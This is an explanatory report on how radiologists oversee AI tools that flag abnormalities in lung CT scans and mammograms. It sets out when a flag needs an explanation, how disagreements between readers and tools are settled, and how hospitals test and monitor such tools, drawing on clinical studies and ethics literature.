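# Human oversight of AI that flags abnormalities in medical images: when a flag needs an explanation and how to settle disagreements

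## What a flagging tool does and what explaining it could mean

A flagging tool is software that marks regions of a medical image, or whole examinations, as possibly abnormal so that a trained person can check them. That person, the reader, is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, though some screening programmes also train radiographers to interpret them. Each mark is called a flag, and most flags are boxes around a spot on the image, sometimes with a score. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use artificial intelligence, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The reader normally makes the final decision, so hospitals have to settle how much the tool should explain and what happens when the reader and the tool disagree.

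A patient arrives at an emergency department with a cough. A radiologist reads the chest CT scan (a stack of X-ray cross-sections), finds nothing of concern and is about to report it as normal, but the software has put a box around a seven-millimetre spot in the right lung. The spot could be an early cancer, a blood vessel seen end-on or a small, harmless lymph node. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the radiologist's problem to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something".

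A detector can find abnormalities that radiologists miss even when most of its marks are false. In *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT* (2024), van den Berk, Jacobs and colleagues ran a detector for lung nodules, which are small opacities up to three centimetres across, on 870 past chest scans from the emergency department of a Dutch university hospital. It made 1,862 marks on 458 of the scans. Three chest radiologists reviewed the marks, and at least two of them agreed that 104, about one in eighteen, were nodules that needed follow-up. The other marks included patches of pneumonia and plugs of mucus. The radiologists on duty, who had worked without the software, had reported 59 nodules for follow-up, and the reviewers upheld 18 of those. Ignoring the detector would therefore have meant missing many real nodules, although following up every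 mark would have included 1,758 that didn't need it.

### From image to box

Most current tools are neural networks, programs whose many internal settings are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer's rules. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) describes a typical detector for lung nodules. The network takes in the scan as a three-dimensional grid of brightness values and computes features at several scales, from fine texture to larger shapes. It then lays preset boxes over the scan and calculates, for each box, a score for how likely it is to contain a nodule and a correction that shifts and resizes it to fit. Several neighbouring boxes often land on the same spot, so a final step removes the duplicates.

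The remaining list of candidate regions, each with a score, is longer than any reader would want. *Tri-Reader* (2026), which presents a free pipeline for lung screening scans, reports about 23 candidates per scan for a standard detector on one test set and 13 for its own multi-stage design. Someone therefore has to choose the operating point, which is the score above which the tool raises a flag. A lower operating point brings up more true nodules but also more false marks. At an average of one false mark per scan, the pipeline found 68% of the nodules in that test set.

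*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design, Google's reader for breast screening, version 1.2, which has three parts. A screening mammogram consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. A whole-case model takes all four and computes one prediction for the woman. A separate box detector works on each image and draws boxes around possible lesions. A hybrid scorer then scores each box, using features from the last layer of the whole-case model. The highest box score becomes the score for the case, so the tool recommends recall, which means calling the woman back for further tests, if even one box scores above the operating point.

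This tool shows users the boxes that cleared the operating point, but no scores for the boxes or the case. A box that barely passed therefore looks the same as one with a very high score. The tool also does not use the woman's earlier mammograms, which human readers routinely compare with the new ones. Warren and colleagues found that it showed no boxes in 93% of the cases without cancer.

A hospital can move the operating point, the threshold for flagging, without changing any of the trained network's calculations. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) chose a Google tool's operating point for each screening service using that service's older mammograms. They then ran the tool in the background of live screening at two London services, where it could not affect any patient. It recommended recall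 for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold. Whether the tool draws a box around a spot therefore depends on both the network's computation and a local decision about how many false alarms a clinic can handle.

### The four jobs

Hospitals use flagging software for four jobs, and regulators in the United States treat several of them as separate device types. Detecting means marking where something may be wrong. Characterising means estimating what a finding is, for instance how likely a nodule is to be malignant. Triage means ordering the worklist so that, for example, a brain scan with a suspected bleed moves to the front of the queue, though a human still reads every scan. Ruling out means ending or reducing human reading of a case because the tool gave it no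 flag or a low score.

A tool that is good at detecting abnormalities can still be poor at showing which ones matter. In *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial products on the scans of 740 patients in Innsbruck, and a radiologist reviewed the marks between five millimetres and three centimetres. Depending on the product, only 24% to 32% of the marks were nodules that needed further work-up, 29% to 50% were clearly benign nodules, and the rest were not nodules, including vessels, part of a rib, a nipple and a tracheostomy tube. Marking a harmless calcified nodule is a correct detection, but it does not help the patient. One of the three products also calculated a malignancy score, which goes beyond detecting nodules towards characterising them.

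Using a tool to rule out abnormalities carries a different risk, because a miss leaves no flag for anyone to question. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, researchers analysed 990 lung screening scans with a commercial tool. It correctly classed 489 as negative, which would have reduced the reading by 49% had the programme relied on it. It also missed lesions in 23 cases that the reference reading had classed as intermediate or positive. The harm was probably small, since all 23 counted as negative under newer European criteria and the tool missed none of the cancers that doctors had treated by the study's cut-off date. However, a pilot of this size cannot exclude rarer, more serious misses.

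Google's mammography reader is hard to assign to just one of these jobs because it both detects abnormalities and gives a verdict on the whole case. In the British studies, that verdict took the place of one of two human readers' opinions.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Every evaluation uses three measures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are diseased. The counts in *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* show how these measures differ. Experts and software each classed 779 scans as positive (suspicious enough for action) or negative.

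| | Software positive | Software negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts positive | 136 | 11 | 147 |
| Experts negative | 136 | 496 | 632 |
| Total | 272 | 507 | 779 |

Sensitivity is 136 out of 147, or 92.5%. Specificity is 496 out of 632, or 78.5%. Positive predictive value is 136 out of 272, or 50%. In this table, "disease" means a scan that experts found suspicious, not proven cancer. Only nine of the 790 people the programme screened for lung cancer had it, so even if the software flagged all nine, only about 3% of the people it flagged had lung cancer.

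Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but only one scan in a hundred is truly positive, instead of nearly one in five as in the table. Of 10,000 scans, 100 are then positive, and the software flags about 93 of them. It also flags about 2,130 of the 9,900 negative scans, so the positive predictive value drops from 50% to about 4%. This is why readers in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, spend much of their time with any flagging tool dismissing false alarms.

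Some programmes guard against individual error by double reading, in which two readers judge the same examination. British breast screening works this way, and the second reader may or may not know the first one's opinion. Arbitration is a further human reading that settles whether to recall the woman. One of the two centres that Warren and colleagues studied sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

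Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote an older description of it as using the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead a reader to accept a false flag or to relax because no flag appeared. Readers can also trust a tool too little. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that one silly false positive can lead a radiologist to write off an otherwise reliable tool.

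### Four things people call explanation

The radiologist with the unexpected box may want an explanation, and the word covers at least four requests.

One kind of explanation describes how the model works in general, including what data it takes in, what its parts do and where it tends to fail. Reviews of the field, such as *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, call this global explanation, and call an explanation of a single prediction local. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, identified six studies that stressed the importance of global explanation to health professionals, including knowledge of when the model makes errors. For example, a reader who knows that Google's tool does not use earlier mammograms can give less weight to a box around a lump that has not changed in six years. But a general account is the same for every patient, so it does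 not explain why the tool put a box around one spot and not the one beside it.

Someone might also ask why the model gave this output for this image. An answer would identify which properties of the image pushed the score over the operating point, and whether the score would have fallen without them.

People also ask what on the image supports the output, meaning evidence a human can check, such as a spiky margin or a cluster of calcium specks. Doctors give each other this sort of justification. The evidence can be sound whether or not the model's score depended on it, and it can be wrong even when the output is right. Kelly and colleagues studied interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening examination and the next one due. Google's AI reader had flagged 25% of these women at the earlier screen, but it marked the precise lesion in only 58% of the flagged cases. In the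 others, the recommendation to recall was correct, but the boxes it drew would have sent a human reader to the wrong place.

Finally, some people use "explanation" to mean the tool's track record: its sensitivity, its false alarms, and its results on similar patients. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, objects that these figures measure outcomes, not reasoning. Its examples include models that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays by relying on the drains that doctors insert to treat them. Such a model scores well in testing but fails on patients who don't have a drain yet and still need a diagnosis.

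Of these four, only an account of why the tool gave this output for this image can be a full explanation, and only if it is faithful to the model's computation. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), written by FDA researchers, calls this property fidelity and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is agreement with what a human expert would point to. The difference matters most for saliency maps, coloured overlays meant to show which pixels influenced the output. A map that highlights the tumour looks convincing, but its colours may reflect little of what the network computed, and the radiologists' review points out that nobody can tell whether they do by looking at the map.

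Anything less, such as where the finding is, what type it is, how confident the tool is, or when it tends to fail, is a partial explanation. Whether confidence scores count as explanations is disputed. Lago and colleagues include them as a form of explainability, while the radiologists' review treats them as a complement to explanation, because a score estimates how reliable a prediction is without giving a reason for it. The review's position is more convincing. A score of 0.9 beside the seven-millimetre spot would help the radiologist decide how hard to look, but would not explain why the tool put a box there.

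By this standard, Google's reader gives its users only a location, which is a thin partial explanation. A full explanation would be hard to give as a mark on the image, even in principle, because the hybrid scorer uses features that the whole-case model computed from all four images. The score of a box can therefore depend on tissue outside it, possibly in the other breast.

### Being able to override and knowing when

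The usual safeguard for such tools is a human in the loop. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes this as people being able to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and treats the power to review as a precondition of control. In image reading, this means that no flag affects a patient until a reader accepts it. When a tool rules out abnormalities in images that nobody then reads, those cases have no human in the loop.

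Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to tell when and how to act. The radiologist in the emergency department has ample causal power, since one click dismisses the box. Epistemic access is harder to get, because the box and the image may not be enough to tell what the spot is.

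*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between the overseer's capability, which includes authority, skill and awareness of the situation, and the feasibility of intervening, which depends on things like time, effort and how often the need arises. Feasibility is a constraint in screening. Kelly and colleagues worked with an average of 25 seconds for one radiologist to read a mammogram, which leaves little time to study a long explanation.

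Radiologists do override AI tools. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a commercial nodule tool with the reports on 650 chest scans, written by radiologists who could see the tool's output. The two agreed completely on only 104 scans (16%). On 340 scans, they differed over a nodule that could affect the patient's management. A senior chest radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two. This suggests the radiologists judged well, although the reviewer could see the original report and may have leaned towards a colleague's view. In the NHS arbitration study of Google's reader, however, the arbitrators rejected some correct recalls along with the many false ones.

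Sterz and colleagues require a human overseer to have only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, and they count explanations as one way among others to provide it. The radiologist with the boxed spot might scroll through the neighbouring slices, see that the spot continues as a tube, and recall that this tool often boxes vessels. The radiologist would then have good grounds for dismissing the flag without an account of what the network computed.

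## Deciding how much explanation each role needs

If a radiologist can follow a boxed spot through the neighbouring slices and recognise a blood vessel, the tool needs to provide only the spot's location. Other outputs are harder to check, and writers on medical ethics disagree about what hospitals should demand of the tool in those cases. Sune Holm (2023) describes two positions. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, clinicians may rely on an opaque tool only if they can get an explanation of why it produced its output. A tool is opaque, or a "black box", when nobody can follow its computation from the image to the result, as is normally the case with large neural networks. On the Validation View, it is enough that the tool has passed established tests of safety and reliability.

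### The case for tested accuracy

Doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have sometimes led them to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials later showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

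If a treatment can be justified by its results alone, perhaps a detector can too. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) collects the published reasons for and against requiring explanations from decision-support software. The reasons against include this comparison with the rest of medicine, as well as worries that explanations added after the fact can cause false confidence and that requiring explainable models can reduce accuracy.

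The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a detector's accuracy can change with the scanner, the patients and the local operating point. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem where it threatens a tool's ability to work in new settings or the decisions that clinicians and machines make together. The drug analogy therefore supports trusting a tool for the task and kind of patient it was tested on, but not much beyond that.

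Durán and Jongsma nevertheless build the fullest defence of opaque tools, which they call computational reliabilism. People are justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

- Developers compare the outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check whether the results reflect core features of the problem or are artefacts of the model.
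- They consider the record of successes and failures in building and running such systems.
- Experts in the field judge and approve the system.

In Durán and Jongsma's example, hospital staff may trust a program's chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable, even though none of them can retrace the calculation. Doctors already use MRI scanners this way, though few could explain how the scanners work.

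Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation software solves the problem. If a second program draws a saliency map for the first one, the user cannot follow the second program's computation either, and so needs a reason to trust that program too. They do accept that insight into a model's workings can add to the evidence that it is reliable.

Believing a result does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) begin their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, with this gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's defence of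 these algorithms compelling but still see reasons for fear.

Flagging tools add a difficulty, because a detector can be reliable even when most of its flags are false. In the Dutch emergency department study, a radiologist who believed every mark would have been wrong about seventeen in eighteen. Good test results justify looking at each mark, but the radiologist cannot tell from them which one matters.

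Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that current methods of explaining individual flags cannot fill that gap. Most of these methods add either a second, simpler model to explain the first or a set of values for how much each part of the input mattered. If the second model matched the first completely and people could understand it, there would be no black box left to explain. So the second model must differ somewhere, and users cannot tell whether it differs in the case in front of them. Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance on that basis. A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, lists similar faults: explanations that are unstable, only weakly faithful to the model and rarely validated in clinics.

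*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, offers the best reply. It accepts that these explanations are approximations but argues that they can still improve a user's working understanding of a tool, make clinician and tool more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. That is plausible for someone who sees hundreds of explanations and learns the tool's tendencies, such as responding to chest drains. For one flag on one patient, the critics have the better argument, because an approximation that fails without any visible sign is a poor reason to order or skip a biopsy.

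### Four reasons to want an explanation

The first benefit people expect from an explanation is help catching the tool's mistakes. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a lung cancer classifier that supports its diagnosis by highlighting an artefact outside the lung, which would lead any radiologist to distrust the diagnosis. Such catches are rare, according to Fok and Weld, because a tool is often wrong for a credible reason, as when it highlights a real nodule that happens to be harmless. A tool can also show a wrong reason for a correct answer, which may lead a user to reject the answer. Google's mammography reader, for example, sometimes flags the right woman but boxes the wrong place. *To explain or not to explain?* also cites some experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

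Patients may also want to challenge a result. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that this is what explainability should mean in medicine: patients should have enough information to contest a diagnosis effectively. (This is Søren Holm, a different author from Sune Holm.) They list thirteen items under four headings:

- **Data:** what types of personal data the tool used, and where they came from.
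- **Bias:** what data the developers trained it on, who labelled those data, and what tests for bias it underwent.
- **Performance:** how accurate it is, how testers established that, which indicators led to this diagnosis, what the alternatives are and how probable, and what would lead to a reconsideration.
- **Division of labour:** what the AI did, what the professionals did, and who is responsible.

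Only one of these items, the indicators behind the diagnosis, concerns how the tool reached its output in the individual case, and Ploug and Holm require far less than a trace of the calculation. They conclude that their standard adds costs for documentation and staff training but does not reduce diagnostic accuracy. A hospital does not have to give every patient all thirteen items, but it must always tell patients that an AI system contributed advice.

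Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, objects that few patients could use such a list. Even someone who knows data science may be unable to judge whether a clinical dataset is sound, and patients would receive the information along with worrying news about their health. Gerdes thinks the list suits the experts who assess and buy these systems. Most of the proposal still holds, though, because a second radiologist could ask the same questions on the patient's behalf, and Ploug and Holm already expect hospitals to train staff to help patients decide whether they have grounds for a challenge.

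A doctor must also be able to answer to the patient. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, open with a patient whose physician judged a CT scan normal while an AI system detected an abnormality. They link accountability to being able to reconstruct the reasons for a course of action. Gerdes describes a harder case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an accurate but opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. If the doctor cannot explain the recommendation, the two cannot properly discuss the choice, and the patient cannot give informed consent. In a later paper, Gerdes (2025) calls this a kind of double paternalism, in which the patient defers to a physician who is following the tool.

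Durán and Jongsma reply that patients need to hear about their options and the risks, which a doctor can explain without explaining the algorithm. This argument often holds in image reading. A doctor can give the patient real reasons by saying, "You have a seven-millimetre spot in your right lung that was not there two years ago, and another scan will show whether it is growing." But the argument fails when the tool's output is the doctor's only reason for the recommendation.

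Finally, people might learn from a tool that is better than they are. Fok and Weld suggest that if explanations could convey the patterns a superior model has found, doctors might apply those patterns themselves. However, a model's patterns are correlations, so applying them can be dangerous. A well-known pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk would have withheld the care that produced the pattern. Learning from a tool therefore requires follow-up research, which a radiologist cannot do partway through a list of scans.

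### Whether AI faces a stricter standard than doctors

Radiologists cannot fully explain their own perception either. An experienced radiologist may sense that a mammogram is abnormal before knowing why, and the reason they give afterwards may have had little to do with that judgment. In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) ask whether medical AI should meet a higher standard than doctors do. In the passages that Gerdes quotes, they write that doctors are expected to balance explainable reasoning against speed, accuracy and the avoidance of bias, and that certifying a tool's accuracy removes the need to explain the tool to patients in detail.

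Ploug and Holm also reject a double standard, but they think doctors and AI systems should face different questions. Asking about a doctor's training data makes no sense, so doctors need their own list of questions, suited to how they learn and work. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Gerdes also quotes, would let the standard depend on what is at stake in the decision, regardless of who or what makes it.

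There is a serious case for asking more of the tool than of a doctor. A doctor has to account for mistakes and can lose a licence over them, but software can't be held accountable this way. Colleagues can ask a doctor whether an old scar might explain a shadow, but most flagging tools don't accept questions. One product may also read scans for hundreds of hospitals, so a single flaw repeats in all of them. Gerdes points out that the lack of accountability can support either side, because proof of accuracy matters more if nobody can fully explain a deep network.

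It is reasonable to ask for more evidence of the tool's accuracy than of a radiologist's, because that evidence is easy to get. A hospital can run the software on thousands of old scans and count the errors, but it could hardly ask each radiologist to read that many.

The comparison with doctors also helps to show which kind of explanation to ask for. Radiologists persuade each other by pointing to evidence on the image, without explaining how their visual systems work. By the same standard, a tool should provide its track record and evidence that users can check on the image, but it need not provide a full explanation. In *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022) examine the tendency to accept lower standards in particular settings and defend what they call local relative explainability. Asking for evidence on the image leaves open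 what to do when there is none to point to.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld offer a simple test for such cases. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. Their standard of success is complementary performance, in which human and AI together do better than either would alone.

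Fok and Weld illustrate the idea with a maze. A program reports that a path exists from the entrance to the exit. A person must either trust the program blindly or solve the maze. If the program draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. The drawing helps because checking a path is much faster than finding one. It helps even if the program is less accurate than the person, and even if the program found its answer in an entirely different way. For a single decision, they therefore consider whether the user can check the result more important than whether the explanation is faithful to the model's computation.

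Fok and Weld compare this idea with 29 experimental results on tasks that range from spotting fake reviews to answering trivia questions. In 21 of them, the explanations did not support verification, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In another three, the team did outperform both, but it also did so without explanations. The five clear successes all involved explanations that people could use to check the answer. These results fit the idea well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, only one result concerned medical treatment (for sepsis), and none came from radiology.

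A box around a visible spot works much like the drawn path. Searching several hundred slices of a chest CT is slow, and inspecting one location is quick. This explains how a tool can help while being wrong most of the time, and Fok and Weld give a small calculation that makes the point. Suppose an AI system that sorts images is right in only 10% of cases, but its users can always tell when it is right. They accept those answers and work out the rest themselves. A person who is right 80% of the time alone then reaches

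0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.82,

or 82%. A person who starts at 50% reaches 55%. The unrealistic part is "always". Experts who inspect the same mark can disagree about it, and each flag that a reader misjudges eats into the gain.

If the program draws a path through a wall of the maze, the person knows that this path is wrong but can't conclude that the maze has no solution. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. The limitation is greater for flagging tools, because when there is no flag, the reader has nothing to inspect.

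### When a supplementary role lowers the need

A tool has a supplementary role when a person reads the whole image anyway and the software only adds marks. Many people think such a tool needs little explanation. Blackman reviews both sides of the debate and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. A supplementary tool does need little explanation when the reader can see the candidate it marks. The reader judges the marked spot from the image and is responsible for that judgement, just as if a colleague had pointed to it without comment.

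The argument weakens when the reader looks at the box and sees nothing abnormal. With Google's mammography tool, for example, a high score may partly reflect tissue outside the box. The reader can't verify such a flag and has to decide whether to trust the tool or their own reading. Fok and Weld advise relying on whichever would be expected to do better, given what is known beforehand. To judge that, the reader needs to know how often flags of this kind turn out to be disease when a competent reader sees nothing there. An overall sensitivity of 92% doesn't provide this rate. More imaging would be sensible if the rate were one in five, but the reader could reasonably dismiss the flag if it were one in five hundred.

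A reader cannot verify a malignancy score by looking at the image, even when the nodule is plainly visible. Suppose the tool gives a nodule a 30% chance of being cancer. If the nodule turns out to be benign, the score may still have been correct, because seven in ten such nodules should be benign. Testing the score requires a large group of cases, in which about three in ten of the nodules that scored 30% should prove malignant. Statisticians call a tool that passes this test calibrated. The reader can still compare the score with visible features such as size, margin and growth, and *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* recommends letting physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. These checks may expose a gross error, such as a score based on a measurement of the wrong structure, but they cannot show that a score of 30% should have been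 10%.

Readers also need time to check flags. If a box takes ten seconds to check, two boxes use up most of the 25 seconds that a radiologist has for an average mammogram. On the Dutch chest scans that had any marks, the detector made about four per scan. A reader who has the skill and authority to reject a flag but no time to examine it will accept most flags or dismiss most of them out of habit. The tool then no longer supplements the reader's judgment, even if that is its official role.

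The same is true if readers search less carefully wherever the tool has drawn no box. Nobody has told them to rely on the absence of a box, and the written procedure still describes a full human reading, but they are to some extent using the tool to rule out disease. How often this happens depends partly on whether readers see the marks before or after their own search.

### Five roles compared

The table below is this report's own synthesis. It applies three questions to the jobs flagging tools do, and separates flags by whether a reader can see them.

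| Role | Can the reader verify the output? | What does an error cost? | What must the tool supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible candidate | Usually, and quickly: the reader can confirm that something is there, though not always what it is | A false flag costs reading time and sometimes a needless follow-up | An exact location, the usual rate of false flags, and the harmless structures it tends to mark |
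| Flag with no visible finding | No, not from the image | Needless tests if the reader follows it, a missed disease if the reader wrongly dismisses it | How often such flags prove correct, and whether the tool used information from outside the box |
| Characterisation | In part: the reader can check visible features but not the probability | A needless biopsy or delayed treatment | A calibrated score, the kinds of patients behind it, and the features or measurements it used, where a reader can check them |
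| Triage order | Only by opening the other scans in the queue | A delay for an urgent patient whom the tool placed too low | The suspected finding and its location, and measured waiting times for urgent cases that it missed |
| Rule-out | Only by reading the whole examination, which cancels the saving | A missed disease that no person had the chance to see | A tested miss rate that includes the severity of the misses, clear limits on which patients qualify, and continuing human checks of a sample |

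Triage ranks scans against each other, so a reader can't check the order by opening only the top scan. The reader can see whether that scan shows a bleed, but not whether the scan in thirtieth place shows one too. Fok and Weld imagine a similar problem, in which a program names the nearest of three exits from a maze. Drawing the path to that exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, and they expect such an explanation to fail unless the program also draws the paths to the other two.

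When software is used for rule-out, its misses are hard to find. In the Brazilian lung screening data, someone would have to read all 507 scans that the software classed as negative to find the 11 it got wrong. Even a faithful account of the computation would help little, because it would contain no trace of a lesion the network never responded to. A random sample of 100 of the negative scans would contain about two of the misses on average. Checking samples would not protect patients whose scans were left out, but over time the hospital would learn how often the tool misses something and how serious the misses are.

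Two tools in the same row can still need different amounts of explanation, because one tool's errors may do more harm than the other's. Gerdes describes an algorithm at a Copenhagen hospital that scores knee osteoarthritis and helps sort patients referred by their family doctors for an MRI scan. It is a black box, which Gerdes considers acceptable because the stakes are low. A tool that prioritizes brain scans by suspected bleeding does a similar job, but an hour's delay can do far more damage.

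How much explanation a flag needs also depends on who reads it. Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *It depends*, tried out versions of a chest X-ray tool with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya. They concluded that designers must adapt a tool's explanations, along with its functions, medical focus and threshold, to the clinic and to its users' expertise. A trainee may be unable to verify a flag that an experienced chest radiologist can verify at a glance. Clinics also differ in whether a reader can ask a colleague. One of the Kenyan hospitals employed a single radiologist, while the largest Danish site had more than a hundred.

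None of the five roles requires a full explanation for each image. Readers who can check the output need only a location and some knowledge of how the tool tends to behave. Otherwise, they depend on how well someone has tested it. Full explanations, if researchers learn to produce them, would be more useful to developers and auditors looking for shortcuts such as the chest drains, because they have days to study a model and can compare thousands of cases.

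## Testing the tool before use and monitoring it afterwards

Readers often have to rely on a tool's test results, so hospitals need to know what good testing involves. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the joint advice of five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They suggest that a tool whose workings nobody can follow may need stronger evidence of performance, including results from several hospitals and trials in settings like the one where clinicians will use it. They also warn that regulatory approval does not guarantee the same accuracy on local patients.

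### Testing on local patients and scanners

Changing the scanner alone can alter a tool's results. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The tool scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers first applied a cut-off of 23 to every machine, then chose a separate cut-off for each.

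| Machine | Flagged, one cut-off | Sensitivity, one cut-off | Flagged, separate cut-offs | Sensitivity, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| All | 18.6% | 83.8% | 12.7% | 85.4% |

A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would not have known that the tool was missing a third of the cancers on Philips images. The median score on those images was 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. An executive at the manufacturer said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Separate cut-offs reduced the flags by nearly a third, but performance on the Philips machine remained poor, and Blum and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to do without the tool on some machines. The exact figures are uncertain because only 35 of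 the women examined on the Philips machine had cancer, and because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same images they used to measure performance, which tends to overstate performance.

This shortage of cancers affects any local test of a screening tool. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, a test on 1,000 consecutive mammograms will include about eight cancers. A tool that finds 90% of cancers would find all eight in about 43% of such tests, but one that finds 80% would do so in about 17%. A hospital can use consecutive examinations to measure false flags, which are plentiful, and add known cancers from earlier years to measure sensitivity. Those should include cancers the human readers missed, or the test will measure only how well the tool agrees with them. Kelly and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up for their 115,973 past mammograms, so they could count many cancers that emerged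 after a negative screen.

They found no systematic disparities between demographic groups. Medical history can matter too, and *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines women who have had breast surgery or who have the small metal clips that doctors leave to mark a biopsy site. A single hospital will rarely have enough cancers in a group like this to measure sensitivity, but it can compare false-flag rates. If the developer never tested the tool on a group, as when a hospital wants to use software for adults on children, Brady and colleagues advise using it with great caution, if at all.

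Past images also cannot show how the tool will behave on current scans. Hospitals can find out by running it silently, so that it analyses new scans but nobody acts on its output. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, did this for eight months at a breast screening service in Birmingham, England, and reviewed the cases where the tool and the human readers disagreed. The readers recalled 416 women in that time, and 78 had breast cancer. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's tool silently, on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, and had to reset the threshold because the scores had shifted from those on the older images.

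### Checking the boxes and listing the failures

When researchers score only the whole examination, they count a recall as correct even if the tool marked the wrong place. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, also checked where the marks fell. They used 600 difficult cases from the mandatory quality assurance tests for British screening readers. The cases included 328 cancers, which experts had outlined using the biopsy reports. At the manufacturer's recommended cut-off, the tool recalled 88.7% of the breasts with cancer and marked 87.5% of the cancers in the right place with a high enough score. Human readers' detection rate fell further when the location also had to be right, from 87.5% to 83.2%.

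The tool put no mark on 13 of the cancers. In one breast it made five marks, none of them on the eight-millimetre tumour, yet the breast still counted as a correct recall. Even the stricter scoring was lenient, because Taib and colleagues ignored marks outside the tumour in a breast with cancer. A tool that made six marks and hit the tumour with one would have received full credit. A hospital repeating the exercise should also count the stray marks, since each could direct a reader or a biopsy to the wrong place. The tool's manufacturer, Lunit, funded the study but had no part in producing it.

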